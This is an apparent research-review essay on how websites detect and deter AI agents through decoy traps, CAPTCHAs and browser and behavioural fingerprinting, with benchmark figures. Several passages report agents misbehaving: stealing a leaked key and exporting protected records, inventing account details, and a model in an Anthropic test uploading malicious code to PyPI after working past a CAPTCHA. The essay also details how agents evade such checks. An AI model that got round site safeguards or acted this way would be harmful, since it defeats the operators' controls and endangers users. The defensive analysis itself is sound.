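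There is only weak evidence that agents explore decoys out of curiosity. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock data service with a real security hole that exposed a working key, then added decoys around it, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key, exported the protected records within six requests and never touched a decoy. Two sessions with one small model don't prove much, but the result makes sense because an agent that has found a way to its goal has no need to explore.

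Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. Another small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent opened the page with the fake key but tried a different, invalid one, and the log doesn't show why. The fake key would probably catch fewer agents elsewhere, because the instructions in this test told the agent which pages to look at. Closing the security hole also prevented all 20 thefts, so the fake key's added benefit was a way to spot the intruder and cut off its access.

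The fake key also caught a legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions but chose the one that looked leaked and lost its access. In another session, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it. Ghifiardi treats the first case as a false alarm, which is correct if the trap was meant to find attackers but not if it was meant only to find AI agents.

Pasquini and colleagues have stronger evidence from more capable models. When their decoy required visitors to name their model as part of an ordinary connection procedure, agents answered correctly in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the request as hostile during the attack. In a separate test with six models, agents told to give a false name did so 92% of the time, but the right model could still be identified from their writing in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction.

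Timing can also detect agents that don't obey planted instructions, although Palisade's speed test depended on a reply to the planted text. One of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys gives the visitor no instructions and records, among other things, how its software handles a slow response and whether it sends several requests at once. From these behaviors, the researchers correctly identified which of four agent programs was visiting in 92% of runs. The behaviors come mostly from the program around the model, so a more cautious model won't remove them, but a software update might.

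These results support using such traps on decoy servers, where the visitor is trying to break in and wants what the decoy offers. Pasquini and colleagues also put a few of their traps on the internet and recorded real attacks, including one by a model and program they hadn't tested. They expect any deception to lose its effect as it becomes public, so they use AI agents to design and test replacements.

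This kind of trap is harder to use on an ordinary website. An agent booking a train has no use for a leaked password and may never encounter one. The railway could put its test in the booking form, which the agent has to complete, but human passengers have to complete it too. The railway would therefore have to look for differences in how people and agents fill it in.

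## Can CAPTCHAs still keep AI agents out, and how long does a new one last?

A railway that wants to test every buyer before payment can use a CAPTCHA. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic. The task should be easy for a person but expensive to automate, so that anyone who registers accounts or copies pages by the thousand bears that expense each time. A site that installs a CAPTCHA is relying on people still being better than software at some quick, simple task. CAPTCHA makers have kept changing the task as software has caught up.

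The first CAPTCHAs, in the early 2000s, asked visitors to type distorted letters. Once neural networks could read the letters, makers turned to grids of photographs. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, for example, the visitor picks every square that contains an object such as a traffic light. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that researchers' programs solved about 71% of these challenges in 2016 and 83% in 2020. By 2024 another program was close to perfect, though only on the kinds of object it had learned. Companies such as Arkose Labs introduced logic puzzles, such as rotating an object or matching icons. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores the visitor's behaviour in the background instead of showing a puzzle, which makes it closer to fingerprinting than to a test. Many sites still prefer v2 because it asks for an explicit check and is easy to install.

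Each of those earlier programs worked only on the puzzles its makers had prepared it for. A language model that can interpret images needs no such preparation, because it can read the instructions and look at the picture. In 2025 a solver called Halligan, built on GPT-4o, passed 60.7% of challenges from 26 families of CAPTCHA without training on any of them. (A family is a group of puzzles that set the same kind of task.)

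### What agents could solve in 2025 and early 2026

In May 2025 most agents still failed most modern CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 225 puzzles of 20 types, inspired by commercial products. It leaves out distorted text and simple picture recognition because ordinary image-recognition programs could already handle both. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The agents ran on Browser Use, each with one of nine models. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%, and the one using GPT-4o solved 5.7%. The agents seem to have tried each type only once, so a score may rest on about 20 puzzles, and a gap of five points may come from a single puzzle.

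The agents often identified what a puzzle required but couldn't carry it out. In one puzzle, o3 worked out that it had to place a dot at the end of a path, but it kept clicking near the middle of the picture. In a sliding puzzle, it had the right plan but failed to line up the piece. It also sometimes relied on the names of image files instead of the images themselves.

Bingo, one of the 20 types, shows how fast this changed. The visitor has to swap two pictures in a small grid so that a line matches. In May 2025, only two of the nine models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, solved any Bingo puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026 leading models were passing 80 to 90% of them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed every puzzle of an easier type, in which the visitor picks out an animal. These results came from the models' default settings,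 without extra time to reason. Liu and colleagues think agents solve such puzzles easily because the puzzles break down into short steps, and an agent can check each step before taking the next.

Some models still failed most Bingo puzzles, however. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), published in September, tested models on a new set of puzzles of the same 20 types. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 93.5% of the Bingo puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48.0% and GPT-5.4 passed only 20.0%, although GPT-5.4 is newer than the GPT-5.2 that did so well in February. The most likely explanation is that agents in *CaptchaArena* had only screenshots and had to click on exact points of the screen, whereas Browser Use, the main tool in the February study, also gives the model a list of the clickable items on the page. A model's pass rate therefore depends partly on the software that runs it.

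### A right answer and a human-like process

Song, Su and colleagues (2026) published more detailed measurements in June 2026 in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". They built ten families of puzzle and tested eight models on them. In some, the visitor types distorted text, clicks photographs or icons in a given order, drags a slider or jigsaw piece into place, or chooses the patch missing from a picture. In others, the visitor selects every picture of one kind, puts swapped tiles back, lines up five pieces on a board, or solves a short logic or arithmetic problem. Each agent worked on a live page, where it could see the result of one action before choosing the next.

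The researchers then made the conditions harder. They surrounded the puzzle with ordinary page content and decoy buttons. They made hard variants of five families, with less room for error or more confusing choices. For eight families, they also checked how the agent reached its answer. The table gives average pass rates, and its last two columns cover those eight families without and with that check.

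| Model | Clean page | Distractions | Hard variants | Answer only | Answer and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% |
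| GLM-5V | 16.2% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |

On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to the 93.3% that people scored in *Open CaptchaWorld*, which used different puzzles. The hard variants lowered its score more than the table suggests. They exist for only five puzzle families, and its average on those five fell some 36 points from about 98% at normal difficulty. Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer stops the stronger models, and five of the eight scored about 98% or more on it. Most of the stronger models did worst at clicking icons in order, where even Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5%.

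The process check had the largest effect. Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 45.0%. The check varies by puzzle. Dragging puzzles require a record of a continuous drag, and puzzles with several click targets fail a visitor whose clicks are implausibly regular. Others fail a visitor who keeps repeating the same wrong choice or whose moves break the rules of the board.

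Suppose the railway asks its buyers to slide a carriage into a gap in a train. It can test the answer, which is where the carriage ended up, or the process, which is how it got there. An agent can see the gap, work out the distance and still move the carriage in a way no human hand would. The answer depends mostly on the model's ability to see and reason, which AI companies are working hard to improve. The movement depends largely on the software that turns the model's decision into clicks and drags. A more capable model may therefore do no better on the process, and different software could do better with the same model.

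The results for individual families fit this explanation. Opus 4.6 fell from 98.25% to 10.0% on the slider and from 96.5% to zero on swapped tiles. On the board puzzle, where the check mostly tests whether each move was legal, it fell only from 63.0% to 60.25%. An agent that solves the puzzle step by step will usually make legal moves anyway.

The exact figures deserve some caution. GPT-5.4 scored higher on swapped tiles with the check (50.25%) than without it (36.5%), even though adding a check can only turn passes into failures. The two conditions must have used different attempts, and scores evidently vary a good deal between attempts. More seriously, *HLL*'s main results don't include people. A strict enough check would also reject some people with a shaky hand or an unusual mouse, so without a human pass rate, site operators can't tell how much of the 23.8% reflects a good test and how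 much reflects a harsh one. The check is also a laboratory substitute for the systems websites actually use, which examine the browser and network address as well.

The gap has since narrowed. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October on nine process-checked families, with decoys on the page and hard variants where these existed. GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 61.1% with an existing agent framework, and GPT-5.5 passed 80.0% with the researchers' own framework. These scores aren't directly comparable with June's because the October conditions were harder. But the October study also tested older models with the same existing framework, and GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and Opus 4.6 passed 38.9%.

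OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. The pass rate on these puzzles rose from about one in nine with GPT-5.4 to two in three with GPT-5.5. By the time *HLL* came out in June, its figure for GPT-5.4 no longer reflected what OpenAI's models could do.

In the October study, GPT-5.5 failed about 30 of 90 puzzles with the existing framework. In 13 of those failures, its answer was correct and only the process check rejected it. In the rest, it never reached a correct answer, so the process check accounts for fewer than half of this model's failures.

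### Puzzles chosen because agents fail them

After showing that agents could solve the older puzzles, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzles around tasks that people do easily and agents do badly. A visitor might have to count the holes in a shape, judge the direction of a shadow or recognise an object from the way it moves. People passed 98.8% of these Next-Gen CAPTCHAs and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 5.9%. Agents using the five other models passed between 0.9% and 3.2%.

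The researchers kept a candidate puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash passed fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people passed more than 90%. Puzzles selected this way are bound to look hard for Gemini 3 Flash, and probably for similar models. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap between models and people, because models from four other companies also failed, and Gemini 3 Flash's final pass rate was 3.2%, far below the cut-off. Still, the study measures how badly one generation of models did on tasks chosen from that generation's weak spots, so it can't show that those weak spots will last.

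Some of these gaps had begun to close even then. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 60% of one family of jigsaws, and GPT-5.2 passed 40% of the colour-counting puzzles. The samples were small. GPT-5.2's score in every family is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it attempted only five puzzles in each and that its overall score of 5.9% represents eight passes out of 135.

Giving a model more time to think helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash went from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest. Changing the agent software moved Opus 4.5's result from zero to 4.4%. In one failed jigsaw, the agent looked at the right part of the page but pressed the submit button without trying to drag a piece. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly struggled to see precisely, remember what they had seen and act on it. This helps defenders only if those abilities improve more slowly than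 reasoning, and the October results on *HLL* suggest that they may not.

Motion Vision CAPTCHA, presented in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), relies entirely on the human ability to recognize shapes from motion. Each test hides a target in a video of moving dots. Any single frame shows little, but when the video plays, the target's dots move differently from those around them, and a person sees a word, a turning object or a walking figure. The visitor then picks the answer from six options.

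People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. The best agent running on Browser Use, with GPT-5.4, scored 16.8%, while random guessing would give 16.7%. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, 20.8%, when it used its own built-in ability to operate a computer. Ten models scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, about what random guessing would give, even though some cost about 40 times as much to run as others.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues made a second version of every puzzle with the background dots removed and everything else unchanged. GPT-5.4's score rose to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 68.0%. The agents could therefore read the question, use the page and recognise many of the targets, but they struggled to separate the targets from the moving background. The exception was recognising human actions, where the best agent reached only 29.5% even without the background. The researchers also tested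 the models without a browser, giving them video frames directly at ten per second. The best score on the full puzzles was then 20.9%, so difficulty using the web page wasn't the main problem.

This is the clearest gap between people and agents in any of these studies, but the puzzle in its current form is too easy to pass by guessing. With six options, a guesser passes one time in six and has a better than even chance of passing within four tries. Liu and colleagues argue that a defence needs to push the machine pass rate close to zero, because one success can be enough to do damage. The railway could require three correct answers in a row. That would cut a guesser's chance to about one in 216, and almost 99% of people would still pass if their mistakes are independent.

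Zhang and colleagues state that they are measuring a gap in current agents and do not claim that machines will never close it. They also tested only general-purpose models. People see the figure in the dots by using differences in motion that are present in the video, and the study did not test software built to detect those differences.

### How long a new design lasts

The Next-Gen results come from models released in late 2025, and the Motion Vision results from models of spring 2026 or earlier. Neither study tested the leading models at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a site that installed either puzzle today would not know how often current models can solve it.

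Designs tested on more than one date give some idea of how quickly agents improve. The solve rate for Bingo rose from almost zero to 80 or 90% in nine months. For *HLL*'s process-checked puzzles, it rose from 11.1% to 66.7% between two OpenAI models released a month apart. When researchers publish a puzzle that agents mostly fail, the best agents will probably pass it most of the time within a year, and possibly much sooner.

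A few designs have lasted longer. *CaptchaArena* includes a type called Dice Count, in which the visitor adds up several dice in a picture. All nine models failed it in May 2025, and sixteen months later the best result was only 22.5%. In another type, the visitor selects every square containing part of a particular object, and no model passed more than 12.5% of these. But people find these types harder too, and passed 83.0% of the Dice Count puzzles and 73.5% of the object puzzles. A railway that relied on the object puzzles would turn away more than a quarter of its human buyers at the first attempt, and disabled passengers would probably suffer most.

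A CAPTCHA design can fail even if general models don't improve, because anyone can train a model on its puzzles. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, with nine billion parameters, on such puzzles and raised its pass rate from 11.4% to 71.7%. The best commercial model in the same test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 69.2%, and people scored 94.1%.

Most Next-Gen families come from a program that can produce an effectively unlimited number of puzzles and mark the answers automatically. This is one of the new designs' main selling points, because nobody can memorise the answers as they could with a fixed collection. However, every puzzle in a family requires the same skill, and an endless supply of marked puzzles is also good material for practising it. The defender would need an endless supply of new families, each of which takes a designer and a round of tests on people.

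Small changes to an existing CAPTCHA seem to keep bots out for even less time. Salman and Bicakci simulated a year in which a website altered the images in its picture-grid CAPTCHA every month to confuse a solver that could learn from experience. The solver recovered every time. They conclude that defenders underestimate how soon a failing bot will recover if they assume it will keep failing. The simulation covered only one kind of CAPTCHA, and the website changed its pictures but not the task. Still, the result suggests that a drop in successful bot visits after an update is weak evidence that the update will keep working.

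For comparison, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from outside web security, puts test-takers into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

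Like the new CAPTCHAs, ARC-AGI-3 consists of tasks that people could do and models could not, and that gap mostly closed in eight months. A CAPTCHA could last longer, for several reasons. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, while agents fail Next-Gen puzzles mainly because of errors in seeing and acting. AI companies compete openly for high benchmark scores but have much less reason to boast about defeating a security measure. A website can also change its puzzles, limit the time and count the attempts. Still, the eight months are a reason not to assume that a gap between 99% and 6% will last.

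### Whether cost and delay still deter

Defenders can reply that if the original aim was to make automation expensive, a solvable CAPTCHA still works when it makes automation slow and costly. Liu and colleagues argue this for their own design. Running GPT-5.2 on their puzzles cost about $3,122 in total, and models with a high reasoning setting could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle that a person finishes in about half a minute.

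The argument about cost is weaker than it looks, because an attacker wouldn't choose GPT-5.2. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 in total and passed 3.2%. If it attempted all 519 puzzles, as its scores suggest, each pass cost about 40 cents. On Motion Vision puzzles, the cheapest model, Qwen3.5-Plus, passed 14.8% of 600 attempts by what amounts to guessing. Those attempts cost $1.52 in total, or less than two cents a pass. Older CAPTCHAs are also cheap to solve. Halligan cost $2.40 per 100 solutions, with a median time of about 22 seconds, and Salman and Bicakci's solver runs on its owner's hardware with no per-puzzle fee.

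Whether 40 cents deters anyone depends on what the CAPTCHA protects. It would ruin a spammer who makes a fraction of a cent from each message. It would hardly trouble a scalper who resells train tickets at a profit of €20, and a passenger whose agent buys one ticket might not notice it. Cost therefore still deters high-volume, low-value abuse, which is a good part of what CAPTCHAs were invented to stop, but it does little against an agent doing a single task.

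The defenders' stronger argument is that CAPTCHAs delay agents, and the best example involves an unusually capable model. In September 2026, Anthropic described a hacking test in which a model got onto the real internet and tried to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public index of Python software. It needed an account, which meant getting past a CAPTCHA. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5. Сизов's *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that the model wrote the malicious code easily, but that hundreds of pages of its 1,022-page transcript were devoted to the CAPTCHA.

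Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a model trying to find the shape that didn't match the others. It repeatedly went over the same images, reconsidered its conclusions, and took so long that the challenge expired and it had to start again. Without the time limit, the puzzle might not have stopped it.

Even so, the limit didn't prevent the harm. Mythos 5 eventually uploaded the malicious package, so it must have obtained an account somehow. The CAPTCHA took a great deal of effort, but a model with a goal and no deadline could keep trying. One transcript also isn't enough to estimate a pass rate, and a model that was stuck on this puzzle might have solved the next one immediately.

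Delaying agents works best when they are in a hurry. A scalper's agents compete for seats in the first minutes of a sale. In the October tests on *HLL*, GPT-5.5 with the existing framework took almost three minutes to work on an average puzzle, which could be too slow to beat human buyers. But an agent booking a seat for next month can spend three minutes or more on a puzzle while its user does something else. The railway's puzzles would hinder these agents least, while still delaying human passengers every time.

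A CAPTCHA is even less useful for telling a site owner who is visiting than for keeping agents out. Passing no longer shows that a visitor is human, at least on puzzles that current models often solve. Failing is weak evidence of an agent, because people far outnumber agents and failed 6.7% of the puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld*. An agent that can't solve the puzzle can also ask its user to do it, as many agents already do with payment forms. A railway site would then have good evidence that a person was at the screen for half a minute, but the agent could still go on to buy the ticket.

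## Can fingerprints tell agents from people?

Fingerprinting uses traces that a visit leaves anyway, so it doesn't have to interrupt a passenger buying a train ticket, as a CAPTCHA does. The traces reach the railway's server in a fixed order: the visitor's network address, the way its software sets up encryption, the headers of its requests, the properties of its browser and, last, the way it types, scrolls and moves the mouse. The server can act sooner on the earlier traces, but the later ones usually distinguish visitors better.

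In laboratory studies from 2026, classifiers that combine several layers distinguished agents from people almost perfectly. It is much less certain that they would work as well on a real website, because the studies used few computers and tested the classifiers only on agents that were also in the training data.

### What each layer reveals

Network addresses reveal some cloud agents, but others connect from addresses that look ordinary. When Fayolle and colleagues sent the cloud version of Browser Use to their test sites, it connected from 35 networks, and an address-reputation service attributed only 2% of its addresses to hosting companies.

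The browser next starts the handshake that sets up encryption by sending an unencrypted list of what it supports. A method called JA4 condenses this list into a short code. According to Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*, the code reflects the version of the encryption protocol, the web protocols the browser prefers, the encryption methods it offers and the optional extensions it lists. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) presents JA4 as the replacement for JA3, a method from 2017. Chrome shuffles the order of its extensions, and Kang and colleagues explain that JA4 sorts them first so that the browser's code stays the same. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* describes making the codes available in the company's firewall rules, so site owners don't have to calculate them.

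A JA4 code identifies the networking software, whoever or whatever is using it. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), scripts and AI agents that used the same tools had identical codes, and ordinary Chrome had the same code as several automated set-ups.

Each request carries headers, which are lines about the browser, its language and the kind of content it wants. Software can easily change them, but they have to agree with each other to look like a real browser's. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 89% of Browser Use's requests contained a combination of headers that no real browser would send. AutoGen's headers contradicted each other about which browser it was in 93% of cases. The headers from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT named headless Chrome, a form of the browser that runs without a visible window, so no cross-checking was needed. Skyvern's headers looked much more like a person's.

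If the visitor's browser runs scripts, the page can check the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and permissions, such as whether the browser allows notifications. Cloud agents often stand out because their operators run many copies of one standard machine. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores and Skyvern reported 32, while the researchers' laptops reported eight.

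Behaviour takes longest to collect because the visitor has to act first. It is also the only layer of a fingerprint that can change when a person hands over to an agent mid-visit, using the same browser on the same laptop.

### Past the defences but still recognisable

Fayolle and colleagues tested whether common defences stop agents and whether a classifier can recognise agents. They built ten versions of a simple website with a clock and a form. One had no defence, seven had one defence, and two combined four defences. To succeed, a visitor had to get past the defence and submit the form.

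Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers tested six agents, along with scripted browsers and simple scrapers, and made 40 visits themselves. The final dataset contains 1,383 visits. Every agent got past the two simplest defences, robots.txt and a blocklist of user-agent strings. The table shows how the agents did against the other five defences in their ordinary modes. Prosopo is a CAPTCHA, Anubis makes the browser complete a calculation, and Turnstile is Cloudflare's background check of the browser. The last column covers two free Cloudflare settings for blocking bots.

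| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare's free settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Browser Use | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
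| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Scripted browsers | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 also passed both combinations. ChatGPT Agent solved the Prosopo puzzle but got stuck on a Turnstile verification page that never finished. It sometimes went to the neighbouring test sites and clicked their buttons, as if a pass from one might work on another. Skyvern got stuck at Prosopo and sometimes tried to open an account on Prosopo's website with invented details.

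"Blocked" doesn't always mean that a defence worked, because the researchers counted refusals as blocks. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts. Some visitors also passed without disguising themselves. Cloudflare's free settings let through cURL, a basic download program that names itself in the user-agent string. The researchers found that the settings only stopped traffic from known data centres, and their university's addresses had a good reputation.

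The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the tool behind each visit, using 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing. They left out the simple scrapers, which don't run scripts. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It was right 59.6% of the time using the network address alone, 45.4% using the JA4 code alone, and 80.6% using both. Accuracy was 93.1% with browser properties alone, which in this study included the headers, and 99.3% with all the layers together.

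The classifier could still recognise the agents that passed every defence, because it had a different task. A deployed defence has to let customers through, so its designers will probably tolerate a slightly odd browser. The classifier only had to decide which of a few known tools a visit most resembled, and its mistakes didn't turn customers away. An agent that gets past Turnstile can therefore still be recognised unless it also matches human visitors on every layer the site records.

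ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the study that identified itself by signing its requests, so the railway wouldn't have needed a classifier to detect it.

### Scoring a single trait

To find out which traits give a tool away, Fayolle and colleagues used a measure they call the V-score. It applies to one value of one trait, such as a screen size of 1280 × 960:

V = P(value | tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

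The first factor is the share of the tool's visits that show the value. The second is the share of all other visits that don't. A score near 1 means that the value appears in almost all of the tool's visits and almost none of the others.

Claude for Chrome's most common handshake appeared in 60% of its visits and about 12% of other visits. About 88% of other visits therefore lacked it, which gives the handshake a score of 0.60 × 0.88 = 0.53. ChatGPT Agent reported a 1280 × 960 screen on every visit and no other visitor did, so that screen size scores 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.

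The second factor depends heavily on who else is in the dataset. Nine of the 20 visits that the researchers made with Chrome had the same handshake as Claude for Chrome. This hardly affects the score because there were so few human visits. If all the other visitors had been people like these, the second factor would have been 0.55 and the score 0.33. Similarly, a 1280 × 960 screen perfectly identifies ChatGPT Agent among a dozen tools and two laptops, but some of the railway's passengers may have the same screen size. The V-score is a good guide to telling these tools apart, but a much weaker guide to how many passengers share a trait with an agent, which the railway needs to know before it blocks anyone.

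### Typing, scrolling and timing

Studies of behaviour usually report F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are right, and recall is the share of agents it finds. Suppose 100 agents visit the railway's site and a classifier flags 80 visits, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here, and it is high only when both are high. When there are several kinds of visitor, researchers usually calculate F1 for each kind and take the average.

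*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students. Each agent completed 1,000 runs on a test site, divided among booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying in a forum. The students contributed 546 sessions on their own computers. The researchers then trained classifiers to identify each agent and to distinguish agents from people.

Browser properties alone gave an F1 of 0.82. Most of the mistakes involved Browser Use, Claude for Chrome and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Behaviour alone gave 0.999, and the two together gave a perfect score.

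The students and the agents behaved very differently. The students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the agents that typed left less than ten. Other agents pasted their text or filled in the field directly. Every agent's pointer appeared at the next button as the click happened, instead of moving across the page as it would under a person's hand. But agents weren't always quicker or briefer than people. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students.

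These habits depend partly on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 from behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser properties brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Flight booking is the task most like buying a train ticket, so the railway shouldn't expect a behavioural classifier from another website to work on its forms without retraining. The researchers give only the average for these tests, so it isn't clear how many of the new errors were between an agent and a person and how many were between two agents.

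A detector also has to identify an agent before the agent finishes its task. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and a classifier using behaviour alone needed about three. The agents typically finished a task within three minutes, so a railway that relied on behaviour alone might not identify an agent until after it had bought a ticket.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same seven agents against Cloudflare's free bot controls. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably detected it because it identified itself.

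Kang and colleagues built situations that might provoke behavioural differences. Besides the hidden button and the mislabelled quiz, their site had two identical-looking forms of which only one worked, a panel that visitors had to scroll to reach a button, and a button whose confirmation appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds late. Six agents went through the pages 30 times each, and thirty people did so once each. The study also included three traditional crawlers for comparison. An autumn 2026 revision of the paper covers recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

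Over a full visit, the timing of requests alone identified the visitor 85.7% of the time, headers 82.0% and connection details 76.7%. Behaviour identified the visitor 100% of the time, with or without the other layers. The result for connection details is well above the 45.4% in Fayolle and colleagues' study, probably because Kang and colleagues used 36 of these details instead of the JA4 code alone.

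Behaviour mattered most for telling apart Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose connections and headers were almost identical. Classifiers that used only the connection or only the headers never identified Gemini correctly, but they identified people with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.95 respectively. It is easier to tell whether a visitor is human than to tell which agent it is.

The combined classifier passed an F1 of 60% after three requests. Loading one web page can take more than three, so the railway could have a first estimate before the visitor clicks on anything, though that estimate would often be wrong. Kang and colleagues suggest starting visitors on a page with nothing sensitive while the site gathers more evidence.

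### The software or the model

Many existing detectors sort visitors into people and bots, and an agent doesn't fit neatly into either group. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation framework. They tested four classifiers whose only categories were people and bots. Three misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth caught every agent. When they added "agent" as a third category, the errors disappeared.

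The researchers traced the difference to Playwright, which doesn't generate the same browser events as a physical mouse. The model's pauses to think did not explain the difference. Detection still worked when the researchers disguised the agent's movements.

This perfect result may overstate how well the classifier separates agents from people. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude was filling in forms, searching and reading articles, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish the activities or the recording methods. The study also covers only one agent.

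Other evidence suggests that the model also leaves traces. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier used an agent's actions on the page to identify which of 14 models was driving it, with an F1 of up to 96%. Both findings can be true, because the automation software determines how a click reaches the page and the model chooses what to click.

For a site owner, the software is probably the more useful sign, because Browser Use, Skyvern and many other agents rely on Playwright or something close to it. A detector that recognises such a framework could catch an agent it has no record of, even one with a new model, but it would also flag ordinary scripts that use the same framework. If the framework's developers changed how it sends clicks, the detector could stop recognising many agents at once.

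### Recognising the agent or the laptop

The near-perfect scores may partly reflect the computers used in the studies. Fayolle and colleagues ran their local agents and made their own visits on the same two Linux laptops, which should have limited hardware differences between the two groups. But the screen size most characteristic of the human visits was 2560 × 1440, while for three of the local agents it was 1920 × 1080, probably because the researchers sometimes had a larger monitor plugged in. A classifier could use that difference to separate people from agents in this study, but the difference would be useless on any other website.

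Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use one of the authors' laptops, to keep the participants' own addresses out of the logs. As a result, the fingerprints labeled human partly reflected that laptop. To check for this, the researchers removed the traits most likely to identify the machine. The F1 score for people based on connection details fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the combined classifier still made no mistakes.

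The behavioural data included which test pages each visitor had opened, a problem that check doesn't resolve. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the people were told to finish all seven. Skipping a page would have marked a visitor as one of these four agents, but a railway's customers have no fixed list of pages to complete.

*FP-Agent* has the most varied group of people, but its local agents ran on three laboratory computers. The students' fingerprints never matched an agent's. Wang and colleagues warn that such matches could still happen in practice, and they almost certainly would. When a passenger uses Claude for Chrome, the agent runs in the passenger's own browser and can use the cookies already stored there. It then has the passenger's address, handshake and most of the same browser properties, so a detector must rely mainly on behaviour.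 The lower scores for behaviour alone on a new task, between 0.63 and 0.80, may therefore be a better guide to real performance than the perfect score.

A more convincing study would have hundreds of people use their own computers, sometimes buying a ticket themselves and sometimes having an agent buy it, but none of these studies did that.

These studies also tested only agents that their detectors had been trained on. Fayolle and colleagues split their visits at random, so for each test visit, the training data included similar visits made by the same tool on the same machines in the same month. Kang and colleagues held back one run of each agent at a time and trained on the other 29 runs. The classifier in *FP-Agent* has no category for an unfamiliar agent, so it has to label one as a person or as one of the seven agents it was trained on. None of these studies included Meta's Muse, the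 source of most of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw in October 2026.

### Disguises that backfire

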